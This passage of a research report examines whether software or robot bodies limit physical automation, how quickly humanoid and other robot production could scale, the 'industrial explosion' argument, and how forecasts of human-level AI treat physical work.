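| Fitting parts together | Automatic finger corrections raise experienced operators' success from 10% to 90% (Liu and colleagues) | Touch sensing and the software to use it |
| Short household tasks | Physical Intelligence's robot succeeds in 52% of attempts (Understanding AI) | Software and training data |
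| Jobs that take hours, such as assembling cabinets | Errors accumulate, and a leading model remembers at most 15 minutes (Understanding AI) | Software |
| Fine handwork at human speed | Remote operators take 3.7 to 9.2 times as long as bare hands (Zhou and colleagues) | Body or controls, with missing touch a likely cause |
| Carrying loads on two legs for a whole shift | A G1 needs 10 minutes of rest after 5 to 15 minutes of work (Understanding AI) | Body |
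| Working on two legs close to children or frail people | 1X excludes families with young children from its home tests (Understanding AI) | Body, because of the danger of falls |

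## Can the intelligence and the body be separated at all?

We can name a main limit for each type of task only if we can judge a robot's software and body separately. Some researchers reject that division. In *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Alan Winfield called the idea that a robot's body and mind are separable "wrong and deeply unhelpful". He thinks engineers have to design them together, and that nobody really understands how.

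### The embodied view

For AI's first thirty years, most research dealt with programs that manipulate symbols. A program about a monkey reaching for bananas, for example, would start from a description of the boxes, the bananas and which objects were above others. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that the right description depends on the task. A monkey deciding whether the bananas are rotten needs a different description, and somebody has to extract it from the raw image. He proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system's representations must be tied to the physical world through sensors and actuators.

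His first robot at MIT, Allen, needed very little description of its surroundings. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer objects, and added up the forces to decide where to move. A second layer of control chose a random direction every ten seconds, and a third steered towards distant places.

Brooks also argued from evolution. By his dates, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, but people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. Moving and sensing took most of that time to evolve, which suggested to him that language and reasoning are "rather simple" once a creature can do those things. He rejected the opposite reading, that the invention of symbols made evolution speed up and AI researchers could therefore start with them, because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically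 grounded ones.

In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) wrote that "intelligence always requires a body" and suggested that even mathematical thinking requires one.

The embodied view combines a strong claim, that general intelligence is impossible without a body, with a weaker one, that the body changes what the software has to do. The weaker claim could be true even if the strong one is false, and it matters more for robots.

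### When mechanics replace control

Pfeifer and Bongard ask readers to imagine picking up a glass with a thimble on every finger. Soft fingertips deform around the glass, so small errors in where they touch it hardly matter. With thimbles, the brain would have to place each finger much more carefully.

A passive walking machine is a set of legs that walks down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or computer. The engineer Tad McGeer built the best-known early examples around 1990. While one foot is on the ground, the other leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum and lands in time to keep the machine from falling. Gravity replaces the energy lost at each footfall.

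The leg's timing comes from its shape. If a uniform leg of length *L* swings freely from the hip through a small angle, it moves from back to front in

π × √(2*L* / 3*g*) seconds,

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². A 90-centimetre leg takes about 0.78 seconds, roughly the pace of a slow stroll, and no program has to decide when to move it.

The machine also needs little energy. On a slope that drops 3 centimetres per metre, gravity gives a 60-kilogram walker about 18 joules for each metre travelled. A similar machine walking on level ground at one metre a second would need about 18 watts of mechanical power from its motors. The earlier battery budget allowed 300 watts for a humanoid's motors, although those also have to move its arms and carry loads.

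But a purely passive walker can't stop on command, climb stairs or recover from a hard push. Its mechanics suit one task at one speed, and a general-purpose robot has to handle many. Recent humanoids rely much more on software. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that engineers now train a neural network in simulation to coordinate the whole body. According to Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, they no longer need to model a leg as a simple pendulum.

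A body can also make perception easier. Pfeifer and Bongard describe Babybot, an Italian robot that had to find objects on a cluttered table. An apple can be hard to pick out in a still image if the background has a similar colour or the light is poor. Babybot's vision system detected only movement, so at first it registered only the robot's own arm. When the arm pushed the apple, the moving area suddenly grew, and the new part was the apple. Image-recognition software has since improved enough that a robot can find most apples without touching them, so this kind of help from the body matters less than it did.

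Examples like these outnumber general rules. Pfeifer and two colleagues, quoted in Science News' *To have a sound mind, a brain needs a body*, acknowledged that researchers had done relatively little to work out in detail how brain and body are connected.

### Motors that survive failed attempts

Sometimes the body determines whether a learning method works. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many movements and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, so it fails often, especially at first. Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried the method on robots long ago, but that with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" when the program makes a mistake or the robot hits something.

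Gears help explain why, because they multiply a motor's resistance to being sped up. In the earlier example, a gear ratio of 100 multiplied it by 10,000. If a foot hits the ground sooner than expected, the motor can't speed up quickly enough to let the leg give way, and the gear teeth take the blow. A ratio of 6 multiplies the resistance by only 36. Kim's actuators, developed for his Cheetah robots, use strong motors with little gearing, so the leg can absorb a blow and software can adjust how springy it is.

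In these actuators, the electric current is also closely proportional to the force, which makes the robot easier to simulate accurately. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics says the usual procedure is to choose such a motor, let the neural network practise a million times in simulation, and then put it on the robot. Most of the failures therefore happen in simulation, where nothing can break, and the real robot has to survive only the mistakes caused by differences between the simulation and the world.

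Kim says that reinforcement learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, "but the hardware was the enabler". He developed that hardware, so he has a reason to emphasise it. The timing fits his account, since humanoids were still falling over constantly in 2015 and Quanta Magazine dates the change in motors to 2016. But deep learning and faster graphics chips were transforming robot software in the same period, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much the motors contributed.

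### Better control for cheaper bodies

Better control can also reduce what the body needs. Kuindersma points out that when a motor's current indicates the force on a joint, designers can leave out dedicated force sensors, which makes the robot cheaper and simpler. The software then has to infer the force from the current.

Software can make up for imprecise parts too. Suppose a cheap, badly calibrated arm misses its target by 10% of the distance it moves. After a 50-centimetre reach, it is 5 centimetres off. If a camera measures the remaining gap and the arm moves again, the error falls to 5 millimetres, and a third movement cuts it to half a millimetre. An arm that couldn't check its position against the target would have to be accurate to one part in a thousand to do as well. The method stops working when the hand hides the target from the camera, or when the remaining error is smaller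 than the looseness in the gears.

Brooks's laboratory built two robots, Tom and Jerry, from toy cars. Each had four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was within a set distance, and its whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. The cars could still avoid obstacles and follow moving objects. Brooks says in *Peer Review* that this approach to control led directly to the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which has sold more than 30 million units. Vacuuming suits a simple body because a robot that bumps into a chair can turn and try another direction, while a robot carrying a glass of water has less room for error.

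Robots often have to move slowly to make up for poor control of force. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares the problem to moving a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely by going slowly. According to Quanta Magazine, this is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid handles car parts very slowly but moves gracefully when it touches only the floor. Engineers could speed Atlas up with lighter, more yielding arms or with software that controls force better, so calling its slowness purely a body problem or purely a software problem would be arbitrary.

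### Chips and the algorithms that suit them

Software and computing hardware depend on each other in a similar way. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are as good or better.

Her main example is the neural network. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's connections, in 1963 and later reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the type of network that later transformed image recognition. But a neural network needs a huge number of multiplications that can all happen at once, while an ordinary processor handles instructions largely one after another and fetches data from memory through a narrow channel.

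Graphics chips, which engineers had designed for games and films, turned out to be good at this. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. Hooker writes that another team did the same task a year later with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Moravec argued that a shortage of computing power can look like a shortage of ideas. Hooker adds that the type of chip matters as well as its speed. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design meant to cope better with rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips, which are optimised for multiplying large tables of numbers. If a general-intelligence algorithm had similar needs, a count of the world's FLOP/s would overstate how well existing computers could run it. Byrnes's critics likewise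 argued that graphics cards handle the brain's sparse connections inefficiently.

Chip makers have good reasons to favour established algorithms. Hooker says that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, and that the chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than three years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers may hold back text diffusion, a method that refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing one token after another. But researchers can influence the chips too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new types of hardware before these are widely available, which would help create a market for them.

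Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. The success of transformers since she wrote doesn't settle the question, because they ran on chips that suited them. McCarthy's test of running a program slowly on a small case is fair to such an idea only if the algorithm's advantages appear at a small scale.

### Intelligence without a body

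Language models are the best test so far of the claim that general intelligence requires a body. They learn mostly from text and images, yet they can translate, write programs and solve very difficult mathematics problems, so the claim was wrong about abilities like these. Turing thought a "brain" without a body might acquire several of them.

Pfeifer and Bongard could reply that they call only physical agents intelligent and that they exempted software from many of their conclusions. That reply would make the strong claim largely a matter of definition, so no test of a language model could refute it.

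Part of Brooks's argument from evolution has held up better. He expected moving and sensing to be harder than reasoning, and machines did learn advanced mathematics before they could reliably fold laundry. But they didn't have to master the physical skills first.

Defenders of the embodied view can reply that language models get their knowledge from people with bodies. A model can learn that wet glasses are slippery because people have dropped them and written about it. So the models don't show that a mind could develop with no connection to the physical world. But if a model can learn enough from what people have written, its developer doesn't need to reproduce the experience behind the writing.

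A more serious reply, which Brooks made, is that the record leaves out touch. Carolina Parada of Google DeepMind told Quanta Magazine that a robot with a vision-language-action model can respond to "I'm thirsty" by working out that it should find and pick up a drink. Three years earlier, a programmer would have had to write those steps. Knowledge from language therefore helps robots plan. But Parada thinks even an internet-sized collection of position data would very likely not be enough, because people opening a bottle also feel the cap resist.

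Supporters of the embodied view also emphasise that an intelligent agent learns by acting and observing the results, but this doesn't have to involve a physical body. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as alternative environments for AI research. An AI model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is also acting and observing the results. Robohub's *why intelligence requires both body and brain* cites a finding that experienced Tetris players rotate the pieces on the screen instead of only in their heads, and solve the problem faster that way. But a program could also rotate the pieces without a body, so the example is better evidence that interaction helps than that a body is necessary.

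In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) agreed with Brooks that a creature can do a surprising amount without reasoning, but thought there was a limit to how far it could get without concepts. Brooks's methods produced a very successful vacuum cleaner, but they haven't led to a robot that can reason like a person.

Whether general intelligence requires a body depends on what "general" includes. A program can do mathematics without a body, but a machine needs one to open an unfamiliar bottle, and probably needs some experience of physical contact to learn to do it well.

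### Counting limits that depend on each other

Pfeifer and Bongard's own principles leave room for separate limits. Their principle of ecological balance says that the complexity of an agent's brain should match that of its sensors and motors. They imagine giving a simple robot with two motors a brain with 10^14 synapses, as many as a human brain, and conclude that the robot would gain nothing. In this report's terms, the body is the bottleneck. (If the robot had an internet connection, such a brain could of course do a great deal of other work.)

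On the embodied view, a robot's performance cannot be divided into a software share and a body share. Suppose a robot fits two parts together in 10% of attempts. Better software alone raises this to 20%, better fingers alone also raise it to 20%, and both together raise it to 90%. The software adds 10 percentage points if it is upgraded before the fingers and 70 if it is upgraded after them, so neither number is its true share of the 80-point improvement.

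An engineer can still measure what better software would do for a robot with a particular body, or what better fingers would do for a robot with particular software. In this sense the limits can be measured separately, but each result can change whenever the other part changes. Remote-control tests, for example, show only what a body can do when a human brain controls it.

The same caution applies to failed experiments. If Kim is right, an engineer who tested reinforcement learning on a walking robot with conventional motors could have concluded that the algorithm didn't work, even though the gears were part of the problem.

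## If capable software came first, how quickly could bodies follow?

Suppose somebody writes the program Byrnes imagines, which could control a robot as well as a person could. Its owner could copy it overnight, and the world's chips might be able to run millions of copies. But a copy that has to load a lorry needs a body, which a factory has to build from motors, gears and batteries. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect that making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even if engineers already had a perfect one.

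### What factories make now

Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of five kinds the world made in 2025. Most of the prices in the table come from *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a Georgetown University guide for policymakers.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Output doubled about every | Typical price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | $50,000 to $500,000, but far less for small ones |
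| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | From about $1,600 |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | $20,000 to $150,000 |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | $15,000 to $80,000 for warehouse models; hundreds of dollars for vacuums |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | From a few hundred dollars |

Most of the wheeled robots are household vacuums, which can't carry crates. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) gives a slightly higher count for arms. Its *Press Releases* (2026) put new industrial robots in 2025 at over 600,000 and the number in use at 5 million. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or around $30,000 a robot.

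Counts of humanoids for the first half of 2026 differ by more than a factor of two. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports an estimate of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) counts over 22,000. IDC counts nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 for China alone. The firms may disagree about which machines are humanoids, since some have wheels and many are small.

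Small robots also lower the average price. Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 sales and $1.6 billion of revenue in 2026, or roughly $27,000 a robot. Unitree's G1 starts at about $16,000, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026). Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes robots for homes, shops and schools that start at about $3,000. Their maker's total output rose from 5,000 to 10,000 in two weeks.

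Few of these machines are used for physical labor. Counterpoint Research estimates that more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in early 2026 went to entertainment, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots in six months. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, concludes that production has exceeded proven demand, and that the robots must now be shown to work reliably and cheaply enough. Capable software would reverse that situation, because buyers would want far more robots than the factories could make.

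### What happened when demand jumped before

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month doubling of humanoid output as a guide to future growth, because it started from a tiny number and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Extending the trend would mean about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Instead, they looked at products for which demand had suddenly soared, and compared the yearly growth of output before and after the surge.

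| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1-fold | 4.65-fold | About 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
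| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most comparable, the shock multiplied the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise its growth to between 3.2- and 5-fold. They estimate that it would then double every 5 to 8 months. Output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months.

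Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, but no government is likely to order them to build robots. However, a machine that could do most manual jobs might be worth more to its buyers than any product in the table. Even with wartime funding, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

### Factories and gears

A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 if cost doesn't matter. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars 8 months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant can take only 6 to 10 months.

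According to La Opinión, Tesla stopped making two car models, converted their production lines to build its Optimus humanoid, and announced in October 2026 that production had begun. Elon Musk's target is 20,000 robots a week by late 2027, about a million a year, though he warned investors that growth would be slow and that reliability remained a central obstacle. The bank J.P. Morgan forecasts far fewer, with 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids from the whole United States by 2030, according to The Standard's *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026).

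Denain and Rivière estimated how much factory space the world would need by starting from a plant where Agility Robotics aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year and assuming it would reach 60% of that target. At that output per unit of floor space, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Those are small workforces for a global industry. But Agility's plant currently makes at most 500 robots a year, so the estimate assumes that the plant's output will rise at least twelvefold.

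Parts could run short sooner. Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one fairly cheap humanoid needs. The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the hips, and each humanoid needs 6. The limit is therefore

3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

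Cycloidal reducers, common in elbows, would also limit production to 500,000 robots a year, since 2 million are made annually and each robot uses 4. The supply of compact strain wave gears, used in wrists, would be enough for a million humanoids, torque sensors and precise position sensors for 1.25 million, and servo motors for about 4.5 million.

Reducers would run out first because almost every major joint needs one and demand for them has always been small. By contrast, factories already make 7 billion cameras and 2 billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year. Ten million humanoids with 3 kilowatt-hours each would use only 1.5% of those batteries.

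The limit of 500,000 assumes that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid. In practice, other machines would need them too. If a robot arm has six joints with a reducer in each, the 570,000 arms made in 2025 used about 3.4 million reducers.

Good hands would lower the limit further. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière think that hands this complex could triple the number of reducers a robot needs, or more. Tripling the number would cut the limit to about 170,000. Finger joints also need much smaller reducers than suppliers now make in bulk. Other parts are scarce too, according to analysts who have such hands in mind. J.P. Morgan lists hands and actuators among the main bottlenecks, and VerWey cites an analysis that lists touch sensors, six-axis torque sensors and planetary roller screws (which turn rotation into a strong straight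 push) as too hard to mass-produce. Reducers are probably the first constraint on building warehouse robots with simple grippers, but hands may well be the first constraint on building a human-level body, which has to button a shirt.

Reducers are far easier to make than chips because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres, and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. They think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible with a shock.

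They then imagine that demand soars at the end of 2027 and estimate yearly output three years later. Factories would be under construction for much of 2028, so production of humanoids and four-legged robots would grow rapidly for only about two years.

| Type | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million a year | 5 to 10 million | Above 15 million |
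| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | Above 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

For wheeled robots, they give only a range based on history, 150 to 600 million a year, which also includes drones. They give no figure for robot arms, but if output doubled every 10 to 16 months from the end of 2027, it would reach about 3 to 8 million a year. All these estimates assume that ordinary people run the factories and that robots don't help to build robots.

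### One worker in a hundred

How long would it take for robots to match 1% of the world's manual workers? Denain and Rivière say only that billions of people do physical work. Suppose the number is 2 billion, so 1% is 20 million. Suppose each robot replaces one worker, perhaps by working a third as fast for three times as many hours, and lasts five years. Suppose also that factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026, close to Counterpoint Research's projection, and double their output every year.

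They would then make 12.8 million in 2034. Adding the four previous years' output gives the number in use:

12.8 + 6.4 + 3.2 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 24.8 million.

A year earlier the total would have been only 12.4 million, so robots would pass the 1% mark in 2034. Other growth factors give very different dates.

| Yearly growth in output | Robots pass 20 million in | Comparable growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 2048 | Drones since 2022 |
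| 1.5-fold | 2039 | Slightly faster than solar panels, smartphones and electric cars |
| 2-fold | 2034 | Slightly slower than four-legged robots since 2022 |
| 3-fold | 2032 | Counterpoint Research's projection for humanoids in 2026 |
| 4-fold | 2031 | Humanoids since 2022 |

The starting output matters much less. If factories actually make 100,000 robots in 2026, the number China expects from its own factories alone, the date moves from 2034 to 2033, assuming output doubles every year. If it takes four robots to do each worker's job, the date moves from 2034 to 2036.

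Fourfold annual growth would mean 12.8 million humanoids in 2030, more than Denain and Rivière find plausible even after a shock. Threefold growth would mean about 4 million, which they would consider possible if capable software arrived soon. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030, or growth of about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the number of robots would pass 20 million in about 2035.

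### Machines and people already in place

Capable software could control existing machines before new bodies were built. Vehicles are the most obvious candidates, because driving consists mostly of steering, accelerating and braking. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) implies that factories make around 100 million cars a year, thousands of times the number of humanoids. Many new vehicles already have cameras and electronic controls, though older ones would need extra equipment. People would still have to load delivery vans and carry parcels to the door.

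The 5 million industrial robots offer less. Even if each could do one person's job, they would replace only 0.25% of 2 billion workers, and most of the robots are already in use. They stand in one place and usually sense little beyond the positions of their own joints. VerWey notes that robot arms handle boxes and car parts well but fail badly with soft, stretchy materials. Better software, with a camera or two, could let them handle more varied parts and switch between products without weeks of engineering. Drones could inspect roofs and deliver light parcels, but they can't do much that requires force.

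People are by far the largest supply of capable bodies. Davidson and Hadshar expect that AI systems good at planning would first direct human workers, a stage they call AI-directed human labour. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI system could watch and give advice during the job. AI systems could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate hundreds of people on a building site. None of this needs better robots, but Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that constant monitoring would take away some of workers' freedom.

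They estimate that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better guidance might double each worker's productivity, better organisation might triple each firm's productivity, and the number of manual workers might double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Multiplying these gives 12, which they round down. The first two figures come from studies of how much the best workers and firms outperform the average.

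Ten seems too high. Part of a top worker's advantage comes from strength and practised hands, which advice through an earpiece can't quickly supply. The best firms may also have better workers and machines, so multiplying the two gains could count some of the advantage twice. Doubling the workforce would achieve little without more tools, materials and floor space. Davidson and Hadshar do allow for the difference in machines by using a smaller gap between firms, and they call their note rough.

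The gain would also do less for robot production than for most industries. If 120,000 people could run the factories for 10 million humanoids a year, labour doesn't limit output. Good management might get a gear factory running sooner, but the factory would still need its machine tools.

### The industrial explosion

In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can then make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar mean that mines, power stations, factories and robots would together produce everything needed for more of each, not that one humanoid would assemble a copy of itself. Production would no longer be limited by human labour, so growth could feed on itself, which they call an industrial explosion. In a third stage, tiny machines would build things atom by atom.

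*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that this feedback could outlast the one in software, because software running on a fixed supply of chips must eventually stop improving. An industry that builds its own factories and more chips can keep growing until natural resources run short.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed at the start of the second stage in two ways. In 2022, US manufacturing produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment it used. If all that value were new buildings and equipment, the total stock would double in about two years. Expert AI management might shorten this to a year or less.

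Their other estimate is based on how soon a robot would earn back its price. A US labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice a labourer's productivity would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and pay for a $100,000 body in five months. But factories for so many robots would have to be built in weeks, which would be extremely expensive, if possible at all. After allowing for this, and for savings on human planning, they again arrive at about a year. Elsewhere in the same note they settle on "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

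Growth would then accelerate, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Take three as an example. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each. The total time is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... years,

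which never exceeds six years, however many doublings follow. Something must stop this long before the number of robots becomes infinite. For a speed limit they turn to biology, where fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

That conclusion relies on extending ordinary learning curves over a billionfold increase, from fewer than 100,000 humanoids to 10^14. Davidson and Hadshar warn that factories or infrastructure could hold back the whole process if they didn't get cheaper as fast as robots.

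The starting speed is doubtful too. The calculation from US manufacturing counts only the manufacturers' own equipment, but manufacturers buy electricity, ore and transport from other industries, which would have to double as well. The payback calculation uses today's wages, but robots' work would lose value as robots became common. Both calculations assume that owners put all the output into further growth. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated factories could double in two years if all of them made more factories, but owners devote only 75% of them to this, so the number doubles about every two and a half years.

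Davidson and Hadshar doubt that natural resources would stop the growth, because past shortages never capped economic growth. Economies found substitutes and new deposits each time, but they took decades to double, which gave them time to search. A first doubling in one to three years is a reasonable guess for an industry that no longer needs human labour, but the suggestion that it could double every week rests on analogies with insects.

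### Could AI also design the robots faster?

VerWey argues that batteries, motors, sensors and actuators improve far more slowly than algorithms. Human engineers set that pace, and companies have slowed it further by each choosing different parts, which leaves suppliers with small orders and thin profits. AI systems designing hardware could compare thousands of designs in simulation, agree on standard parts, and plan each physical test to learn as much as possible from it.

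*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much extra thinking could speed up research if the amount of laboratory work stayed fixed. It treats thinking as about 70% of what research needs. In its formula, making research ten times as fast takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times if physical work didn't matter. Copying software could easily supply that much thinking. But the formula assumes that extra thinking can always replace experiments, though with diminishing returns. If the two are complements, as they may be in AI research, a shortage of experiments would cap progress.

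Some tests take a long time because they measure things that happen slowly, such as wear. At the pace of the durability test by Capuano and colleagues, a robot hand would need 60 days to complete the million cycles that Pei expects industry to require. A laboratory could test a thousand designs at once, but if each round depends on what wore out in the last, five rounds would still take ten months. Harsher loads can shorten a test, provided that parts still fail as they would in normal use. Faster design alone would not shorten building and testing. If a new robot needs a year of design and a year of building and testing, designing it ten times as fast cuts the total from 24 months to about 13.

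Mining would become a constraint later. A car weighs about ten times as much as a humanoid, so 10 million humanoids weigh about as much as a million cars, or 1% of a year's car production. The first tens of millions would hardly affect demand for steel and aluminium, though they might strain supplies of materials such as those in motor magnets. Billions of robots would need new mines, and a mine often takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production. AI could speed up the surveys and paperwork much more than the digging.

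AI designers might help soonest by avoiding the scarce parts. A robot with wheels instead of legs needs no reducers for hips, knees and ankles, and one with simple grippers needs none for fingers. Such a robot could do much warehouse work, and Denain and Rivière note that robots with good software have already done precise work with simple grippers.

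## How do forecasts of AI treat the two limits?

If capable software could arrive years before there are enough capable robot bodies, "human-level AI" has at least two possible arrival dates. Most published forecasts give only one, and readers have to check how each forecast defines the term to know which date it means.

### Five definitions

Two of the best-known forecasts are on Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions. The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its tests cover conversation, language puzzles, school mathematics and a video game, so the AI needs no body. The harder question is *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

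Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, and others about "full automation of labor". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

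The Metaculus dates come from the site's list of questions on 26 July 2026.

| Milestone | Central wording | Physical work | Median date | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | "a single unified software system" that passes the tests above | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | "a single unified software system" that, among other things, can build a model car "when equipped with appropriate actuators" | One assembly task | October 2032 | July 2026 |
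| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | All of it | 2047 | October 2023 |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Whatever the job, "machines could be built" to do it at lower cost and to a higher standard than people | All of it | 2116 | October 2023 |
| Artificial general intelligence (Forecasting Research Institute) | Can "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation" | None | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

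Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a small prediction market that copies the harder Metaculus question, lists the criteria in full. The AI has to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, by following written instructions. The criteria allow "appropriate actuators", so its developers can use whatever arms and grippers suit the job. One demonstration is enough, and there is no limit on the robot's price or speed. An arm bolted to a laboratory bench would qualify, even if it couldn't lift a box or work safely beside a person. This is mostly a test of software, although somebody still has to build fingers that can handle small parts.

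The survey's two definitions are far more demanding, since they include plumbing, nursing and every other physical job. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." For example, it must be possible to build a machine that loads lorries more cheaply than people do, but such machines need not be built in large numbers. So none of the five dates is a forecast of when robots will do a large share of the world's physical work.

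### How much of the gap is physical?

The two Metaculus dates are a little over four years apart. The model car can't explain the whole gap, because the questions differ in other ways. The harder question also requires the AI to hold a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also score highly on a broad set of exams and on programming problems.

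Another forecast, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, gives a rough idea of the physical part. In June 2026, 19 people gave a median of August 2030 for robots building a computer on their own. If robots could also assemble a model car by then, the physical test would account for about two of the four years. But 19 people is a small group, and a model car may have smaller and fiddlier parts than a computer.

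The gap has also narrowed. In late October 2025, the forecast date was October 2027 for Anthony's question and June 2033 for the harder one, more than five and a half years apart. Since then the easier date has moved ten months later and the harder one eight months earlier. The delay to the easier date probably has more to do with the particular tests, and with whether anyone will bother to run them, than with AI's abilities. AI did not get worse in those months, and the best models do mathematics far beyond any school exam.

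The gap in the researchers' survey is 69 years, and the definitions don't explain it by a difference in physical work, because both include all physical work. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for it. Respondents may have pictured different things. Before the question about full automation, they answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and were then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs such as surgery may have led them to give more weight to the need for robot bodies than the phrase "machine intelligence" did.

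Some evidence suggests that researchers think about these jobs differently. Compared with a similar survey in 2016, the 2023 respondents expected machines to replace AI researchers sooner, but truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople later. However, the wording of a question can by itself shift these dates by many years. Respondents asked for a year for each probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those asked for a probability for each year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* favours combining the answers about high-level machine intelligence and full automation into one forecast, though with only moderate confidence. That seems more sensible than quoting either date alone.

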